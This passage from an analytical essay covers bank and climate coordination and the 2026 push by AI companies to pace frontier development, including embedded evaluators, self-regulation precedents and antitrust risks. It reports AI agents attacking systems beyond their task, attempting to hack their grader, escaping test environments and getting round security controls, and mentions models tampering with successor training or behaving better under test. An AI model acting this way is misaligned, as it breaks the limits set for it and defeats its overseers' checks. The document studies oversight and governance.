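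This looks like Granovetter's chain reaction in reverse. A bank unwilling to leave first could still leave fifth, because by then it would attract less criticism for going and more political attention for staying. The American departures are weak evidence of this, because the same election raised the risk for all six banks at once and they might have left independently. The later departures are stronger evidence, because banks in Canada, Japan and Europe were less exposed to US state politics, though all the large ones do business in the US, and they left in clusters after their peers had gone. Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap* (2025) attributes the first exits to fear of antitrust lawsuits and says that Trump's inauguration accelerated them.

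Wells Fargo abandoned its climate targets, but the other five large American banks initially kept theirs after quitting the alliance, according to the Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, considers those targets inadequate and says banks have continued to finance new fossil fuel projects. Singapore's three large banks also kept their climate plans. In a 2024 study of lending in Europe, Parinitha Sastry, David Marques-Ibanez and Emil Verner found that banks with climate commitments hadn't cut their lending to polluting companies any more than other banks had. The alliance seems to have changed what banks said much more than what they did, which may be why its members left so easily.

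A sister group for asset managers suspended its work in January 2025 after BlackRock, the largest firm in the industry, left. The group resumed work that October without asking members to commit to net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

### Lower forecasts, high emissions

The United States has also left the Paris Agreement twice. Its first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and it rejoined under President Biden the following February. The second took effect in January 2026. UNEP's researchers expect the change in American policy to add about 0.1°C of warming by 2100, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026).

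Unlike the banks, other countries have not followed the United States, at least in what they do. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, 70% of the total increase across countries where emissions grew. In the other large economies, emissions fell or grew more slowly. A country that installs cheap solar panels gets the electricity whatever the United States does, whereas a bank gained little by staying in a shrinking alliance.

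Supporters of the Paris Agreement can point to falling warming forecasts. When governments signed it, the world was heading for about 4°C of warming, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. UNEP now expects 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges. Emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 but have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016. UNEP also says, in a summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), that solar and wind power have outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts and that climate policies have measurably reduced emissions.

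Measured against the goal, the same decade looks much worse. UNEP says the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C. The best remaining path would have warming peak at 1.7°C to 1.8°C before falling, and it requires much larger cuts than countries have pledged:

| Year | Cut needed from 2025 levels | Cut if countries carry out their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18% | 5–8% |
| 2035 | 45% | 11–15% |

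Warming projections can also fall without anyone doing more. Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* explains that the projections in UNEP's 2025 report were 0.3°C lower than the year before, but that a third of the drop came from a change in method. The projected warming if countries fully implement their pledges then rose by about 0.1°C in 2026, partly because of the American withdrawal.

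The two readings are compatible. Where clean technology became cheap, countries have done more than Nordhaus's model would predict, but elsewhere they have accepted few large costs. If that pattern holds, further progress will depend on making low-carbon steel, cement and aviation cheaper, or on penalties much stronger than any now in force.

### Evidence and a convener were not enough

Climate has met two of the seven conditions for decades: almost every government accepts the evidence, and the UN acts as convener. Compliance is fairly visible, because countries report their emissions and others can check their fuel use. Affordable substitutes arrived late and only for some uses. Rich countries promised poorer ones $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020 but, by the OECD's count, first reached that sum in 2022. There are too many actors for agreement to come easily. The EU's border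 charge is the only substantial penalty for refusing, and in the case of the banks' alliance, the penalty fell on those who joined.

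## How AI companies came to call for a slower pace in 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI developers in an open letter to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months, but no leading company did so. Anthropic had promised in its safety policy to stop if its models outgrew its safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause alone. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Seven months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the whole industry had to slow down, and leaders of three rival companies agreed within nine hours.

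Anthropic no longer promised to hold back alone, but in June it said it would favour a pause if well-resourced labs in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). It loosely modelled the idea on nuclear arms control, according to Scientific American, but offered few specifics.

### The staff statement and the summer's incidents

On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later 1,171. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They said every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international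 effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The signatories asked only for pacing to be made possible, not for anyone to start it. Junior staff signed, but so did Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

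Evidence of danger also emerged that summer. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, named after the AI developer and a site where people share models, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to break into the system grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also escaped their test environments, and that some of them broke into real systems.

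In early September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning that AI threatened humanity. Politicians were paying attention by then, with midterm elections due in November. Some members of Congress wanted to cancel a recess to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to ban the most advanced systems. On 9 September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI was calling for a slower race.

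### Nine hours on 12 September

Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) gives the times of other AI leaders' responses in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, although he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said the essay's direction was correct but the details needed work.

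In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that the OpenAI–Hugging Face agents had been badly misaligned, meaning that their aims differed from what people wanted of them. He feared that in six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

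He also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little about alignment from the extra time. He compared studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

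Amodei's plan had three steps, each of which needs more actors than the last:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access, who check whether it follows its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei thought that governments would have to help, partly because competition law might forbid some of these agreements.
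3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

The first step is meant to make the others possible, since a company can hardly trust a rival's promise to slow down if nobody can check it. The third step limits the second because, Amodei wrote, if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them.

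### The White House chooses self-policing

President Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would help China, according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026). Vice-President JD Vance said the companies were begging the government to regulate them, and the headline of TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* added that nobody seemed willing to slow the race.

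On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to four layers of control over frontier models, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems
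- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. But the accord creates no legal duties, and none of its four layers limits how fast anyone may build. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as settled. Both men could welcome the text because it left open whether laws would follow.

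### Five principles for a law

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November, after an election that the Democrats had won partly on public hostility to AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with five elements. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*).

| Principle | What the law would require |
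|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders; government power to block releases, training and internal use |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for outside assessors at every frontier company |
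| Speed limit | A wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a much more capable model may help to improve future ones |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment beyond certain capability levels without matching gains in safety and security |

The speed limit is the newest idea. If each model speeds up the work on the next, generations can follow one another faster and faster. A wait slows this loop because researchers have to keep working with the older models until the new one becomes available. A 90-day wait limits the loop to at most about four generations a year, while a 14-day wait allows up to 26. Much depends on how the rule defines "significantly greater" capabilities, because a company could stay within it by improving its models in many small steps.

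The fifth principle is harder to apply, because somebody has to decide whether safety has improved enough. Amodei suggested that Congress could assign this decision to a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. He also considered a cap on the computing power that companies spend on AI research, but preferred thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) prefers the cap. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments give some support to the cap, since players stopped cooperating when they didn't know where the danger began. Companies are more likely to agree on whether a rival has exceeded a computing budget than on whether its safeguards are good enough.

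Other leaders spoke up within hours. In an essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each new threshold (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, Axios, 2026; text in Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for global action.

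### Was it a chain reaction?

The events of that Saturday in September resemble Granovetter's model of a crowd, in which each person joins once enough others have. Amodei acted first, followed by Musk, Altman and Hassabis in that order. Musk's case is the strongest evidence for this reading, because he had previously refused to join and quoted Amodei when he changed his mind.

The evidence that Altman was responding to Amodei is weaker. OpenAI had made its own appeal three days earlier, and in an interview on the Friday Altman had already said that the company would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. All four men had also seen the same incidents and faced the same threat of legislation. Similarly, the large American banks that quit their climate alliance after the 2024 election had reacted to a shared event as well as to one another. The most likely explanation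 is that the events of the summer made everyone more willing to call for a slower pace, and that Amodei's essay then determined the day they did so.

The July statement showed people at rival companies that they shared a view on pacing, in a way that private conversations could not. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". An OpenAI researcher who favoured pacing could now see that senior people at Anthropic and Meta did too, and those people could see that senior people at OpenAI agreed. After 12 September, the companies' leaders could also see this about one another.

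However, their public wish for coordination did not mean they were ready to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. The leaders also lacked a focal point. In November Amodei proposed a number of days, while Altman and Brockman proposed a limit measured against human intelligence. A company that wanted to match its rivals' restraint would not have known which measure to adopt.

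### What the companies did

Endorsing an essay costs almost nothing, so conduct is the better test. Musk's and Hassabis's posts of 12 September announced no delay. OpenAI and Anthropic did report delays, and the evidence for them is the companies' own word:

| Company | Reported step | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delayed training of its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security controls and reached the internet | Altman and Brockman |
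| OpenAI | Put off its stock market listing until it could be confident in its safety decisions | Altman |
| Anthropic | Moved the start of its next model's training from November to January at the earliest | Amodei |
| Anthropic | Paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse | Amodei |
| Anthropic | Limited employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring | Amodei |
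| Anthropic | Adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones | Amodei |

In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) traces OpenAI's training delay to Altman and Brockman's November essay. That delay followed a security failure, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would give up to slow its pace. Postponing the stock market listing does not by itself slow research, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the end of September (Basu).

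Anthropic's six-week training delay is better evidence. Amodei said no incident had prompted it, and called six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company also moved more than 100 people to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Anthropic says it used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

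AI companies still kept releasing products. On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, OpenAI presented a range of products meant to make AI more capable and independent, including a new personal assistant. Meta introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October and claimed it led the field on agent tasks. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei announced the pause in releases.

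Releases are an imperfect measure of pace, because a company can withhold a model from customers and still use it to build the next one. Work inside the companies seems to have sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has staff embedded at Anthropic, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

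Lifland estimated how much Anthropic's steps would slow things down. The AI Futures Project's model measures the delay until AI can do all AI research, and until it can do nearly all white-collar work:

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, adopted throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

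In the same model, putting off one training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because researchers continue their other work in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate, and all the figures are medians of very wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait may also overstate its effect, because it assumes that the wait covers every small improvement.

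Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six weeks. A company that starts a training run late may lose customers to a rival only three months behind, so the delay could be expensive for Anthropic while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives. The cooperation so far is shallow, in the sense Downs and colleagues used for treaties, even if it cost Anthropic a good deal.

### Small steps alone, large steps together

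The companies promised to take smaller steps on their own but wanted larger ones to bind their competitors too. Anthropic waits 14 days voluntarily, but wants the law to make everyone wait 60 to 90. It gave evaluators access without conditions, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same and need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But Altman and Brockman want any limits on intelligence to be shared, and Anthropic would support a full pause only if its competitors in several countries stopped as well. Amodei described his company's recent measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

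The ten-actor model would predict this, because in it an actor takes the steps that are worth taking even if nobody follows, and makes the rest depend on what others do. The gap between 14 days and 60 roughly shows how much restraint Anthropic thinks competition prevents. Amodei drew the same conclusion when he wrote that only a legal mandate could ensure "universal compliance".

Amodei still expects Anthropic's example to have some influence on other companies, through what he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits people who like it, and asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Amodei says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This may well work for measures that a company would rather adopt than lose a recruit, but it is less likely to persuade a rival to give up months of progress.

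### Alarm, advantage or too little

On the night of 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their call for a slower pace was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favour the firms the rules are supposed to restrain. Anthropic has since taken some voluntary steps, and Sacks has repeated the charge, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

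Leading companies sometimes profit from regulation, as DuPont expected to when governments restricted CFCs. But several details of Amodei's proposal fit poorly with the accusation that he is seeking such an advantage. His rules would apply only near the frontier, sparing the small competitors that a dominant firm would most want to burden. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. By contrast, when the tobacco companies negotiated their national deal in 1997, one of their main requests was protection from lawsuits.

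*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but objects that Anthropic was winning the race, wanted the government to require practices it had already adopted, and could revise its proposals whenever they got in its way. Karpf argues that the government should set the pace using powers it already has, and that a company's good intentions are no substitute. He also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest such sale on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares then rose on news of the model's delay. One day's trading proves little, but investors evidently did not expect the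 delay to hurt the company much.

Events of the past year support Karpf's doubt about leaving the matter to the companies. On the day Brockman signed the White House accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Even when a company's staff and its head are sincerely alarmed, the company may not act on that alarm.

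Critics who worry most about AI have a different complaint. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but calls the "top" towards which Anthropic is racing "woefully inadequate". Anthropic tries to stay in the lead to raise other companies' standards, but this also pushes them to build more powerful AI sooner. Mowshowitz doubts that the trade-off is worthwhile, particularly since Amodei concedes that a company in second place can still influence the rest.

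Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risks "very small". He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland expects that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, which Amodei puts at six to twelve months at most. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and use the time to negotiate.

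## Whether rival companies can police one another

The only public evidence for most of the delays that AI companies reported in 2026 is the companies' own statements. A promise to go slower also becomes harder to keep as more rivals keep theirs, because a company that secretly breaks its promise then gains a larger advantage. Competitors who want to rely on such promises need a way to detect breaches and a way to penalize them. The American nuclear power and chemical industries tried to provide both for themselves after disasters had turned the public against them.

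### How nuclear operators came to inspect one another

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut the flow of emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made a similar mistake when a similar valve stuck open 18 months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

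The accident hurt every company with a reactor. Regulators ordered other plants with reactors from the same manufacturer to close for changes, and stopped licensing new reactors for a time. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) reports that operators concluded another serious accident anywhere could end nuclear power throughout the country. Each company's future therefore depended on the worst-run plant, just as the protection from Hirshleifer's sea wall depends on its lowest section.

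American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, and every American company with a nuclear plant joined. Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of about 20 people, some of them on loan from other operators. The team spends about two weeks watching the staff work and interviewing them. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It also collects reports of mishaps from every plant and circulates the lessons.

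INPO kept its plant ratings from the public, but at a yearly meeting its president showed the heads of all the companies one another's ratings, by name. Chief executives whose plants had scored badly had to sit among the peers whose opinions mattered most to them and whose businesses those plants endangered.

The operators also had money at stake. Their mutual insurer required INPO membership and considered the ratings when setting premiums. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, required all reactor owners to contribute if an accident at any one plant caused more damage than that plant's insurance covered.

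INPO could not close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could, and Rees likens the commission to a gorilla in the closet. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why INPO needed that threat as well as peer pressure. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to fix the problems. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent Philadelphia Electric's board a scathing letter, and the company's chief executive soon left.

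In 1980 the typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the early 1990s it had fewer than two. INPO wasn't solely responsible for the improvement. The commission tightened its own rules after 1979, and operators already had reason to prevent shutdowns because they lose money whenever a reactor stops. Inspections also missed serious damage. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, although both INPO and the commission had been inspecting the plant for years.

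Two features of the arrangement would be hard to copy. Most electricity companies in the 1980s were regional monopolies, so a company in Ohio could help one in Pennsylvania run its reactor better without losing customers to it. The public also had to trust INPO's findings without seeing its reports. A campaign group sued for the reports, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the commission could keep its copies confidential. Defenders of secrecy argued that plant staff would speak less frankly if their words might become public.

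### Responsible Care, a code without sanctions

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Four years later the American chemical industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada. Members had to endorse its principles and work towards codes of practice on subjects such as preventing pollution and planning for emergencies. The companies graded their own progress, and the association did not send inspectors or expel members that fell short.

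Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used mandatory federal reports of toxic emissions to follow 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's total with what they would expect for its size and industry.

Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a firm can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expense to others. Emissions fell in both groups, however, so King and Lenox could not rule out that the programme had helped by pushing the whole industry to improve.

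Later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found mixed results. In one, from 2013, members' plants emitted about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. In another, membership cut the likelihood of an accident by more than two thirds. Companies' incentives may explain both results. An explosion damages the firm that suffers it and frightens the neighbours of every other chemical plant, so companies have reason to prevent explosions and to press others to do the same. Routine emissions rarely make the news, and a firm that cuts them shares the credit with the rest of the industry.

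The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, strengthened the programme in the 2000s. Members had to hire outside auditors to certify their management systems and had to publish performance data. Certification is still a limited check, because an auditor can confirm that a company has good procedures without finding that it pollutes less.

### What outsiders can see of an AI company

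King and Lenox could check the chemical companies' record because the law made factories report their emissions. No comparable public register covers the training of AI models. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, read its developer's safety reports, and estimate the size of a data centre from satellite pictures and its power supply. But they can't easily tell whether the computers inside are running models for customers or training a new one.

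Testing a finished model also comes too late for some dangers. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, argues that such tests could not have caught the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might do serious harm while only employees can use it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Safety also depends on whether a company monitors every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning, and questioning the model can't reveal either. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test.

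Even from inside a company, the pace of progress is difficult to measure. The nonprofit METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Their central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When they included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

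Because of this imprecision, a company that agreed with its rivals to halve its rate of progress could ignore the agreement and plausibly claim to have kept it. An inspector could more easily check a start date for training, a computing budget, or a waiting period like Anthropic's 14 days.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are the nearest thing the AI industry has to INPO's inspection teams. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, sets out what would make them credible. In it, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, called for several evaluating organisations at each company, with protection from retaliatory lawsuits and direct access to the board. They also said that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the company.

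Anthropic went furthest, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment and can work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions.

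Competition can, however, lead a company to withhold the evidence behind an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to disclose that redactions had been made, and it also disagreed with the company in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

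OpenAI moved later and more cautiously. In September it published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which would give a company time to fix problems before the findings appeared, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. On 16 November it named four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls and whether anyone would notice.
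- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour over six weeks from early December.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its own access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved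 in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

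The published terms can be set against the forum's conditions:

| Term | AI Evaluator Forum's minimum | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as highly privileged employees | Employee-like | A few models and selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Payment | None that depends on the findings | None, but free use of models | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
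| What the company may remove | Only material that threatens listed interests, such as security or privacy | Any non-public information | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator may reveal about removals | The terms and limits of its work | Whether its findings depended on them | Whether they affected its conclusions |

Other companies had taken smaller steps. Google and Meta, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a one-month exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Google, Meta and xAI promised in the White House accord of September to use outside auditors or evaluators.

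Who should pay evaluators remains unsettled. METR and Transluce refuse money from the companies they assess, which protects their independence but leaves them reliant on donors. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, but conceded that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also agreed in late 2025 to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Anthropic's models with clients, which looks like the kind of other significant business that the forum warned against in its letter.

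A more serious gap is that a bad report has no consequences. INPO's ratings affected insurance premiums and, at worst, brought in a regulator. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't influence development decisions. At OpenAI, Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a board safety committee, which is a start, but the committee is part of the organisation under review.

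The redactions also limit what evaluators can do for rivals. The information that would best show OpenAI whether Anthropic was keeping to a slower pace is also the information Anthropic most wants to hide from OpenAI. An evaluator with staff at both companies could tell each whether the other had kept an agreed limit, without revealing how the other company's models work. METR is already close to that position. But competition lawyers are wary of intermediaries who carry assurances between rivals, so this solution would create a legal problem.

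### Plans for a standards body

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a body to set standards for frontier AI. In 2025 he had suggested a more ambitious pairing of an international research centre modelled on the physics laboratory CERN with an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

By September 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were privately discussing a narrower version, an industry-wide safety body, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), which cites the technology news site The Information. The body could set common standards and create checkpoints for developers to pass as their models become more powerful. The companies had not agreed to the idea.

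Such a body would convene companies, and it could make their promises comparable by defining terms. Mengesha points out that the nuclear industry has a standard vocabulary for classifying incidents, so operators and governments don't have to argue about meanings in a crisis. AI incidents are harder to classify. For example, an AI system that copies itself outside its developer's control but cannot improve itself fits no obvious category. Companies may also prefer to keep their terms vague, because clear triggers for action would weaken their bargaining position with regulators and competitors.

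The body's powers would determine whether it resembled INPO or the early Responsible Care. With three founders, each would have reason to go easy on the others in return for the same treatment. A body without inspectors or penalties might also attract the companies most in need of a better reputation, as Responsible Care did.

### When a joint slowdown breaks the law

Rivals who agree to slow down may be breaking the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement to limit output as harshly as one to fix prices, because customers get less for their money either way. Good motives are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous.

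Rivals have also used joint restraint to avoid making products safer. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. They settled without admitting guilt. If they had been free to justify the agreement as careful pacing of an unproven technology, they might have delayed cleaner cars for longer.

Much depends on what the companies actually do:

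| Conduct | Example in AI | Position under US law |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel decisions | Each company delays a model on its own judgement after seeing a rival do so | Lawful without an agreement, even if each hopes the others will follow |
| Shared safety standards | Companies agree on how to test models or report incidents | Often lawful, because courts weigh the benefits; riskier if a standard shuts out a rival |
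| Agreed limit on output | Companies agree not to train a more powerful model before a certain date | Most at risk, because courts may refuse to weigh the benefits |

A court might examine an agreement to slow research more patiently than it would a production quota, because research is not quite the same as output. Few precedents settle the matter. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026), published on the French technology site Clubic, reports that American competition law specialists feared a collective slowdown could count as an illegal agreement.

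On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they allege that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through their leaders' public exchange on 12 September, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They cite the July staff statement as evidence that the coordination began earlier.

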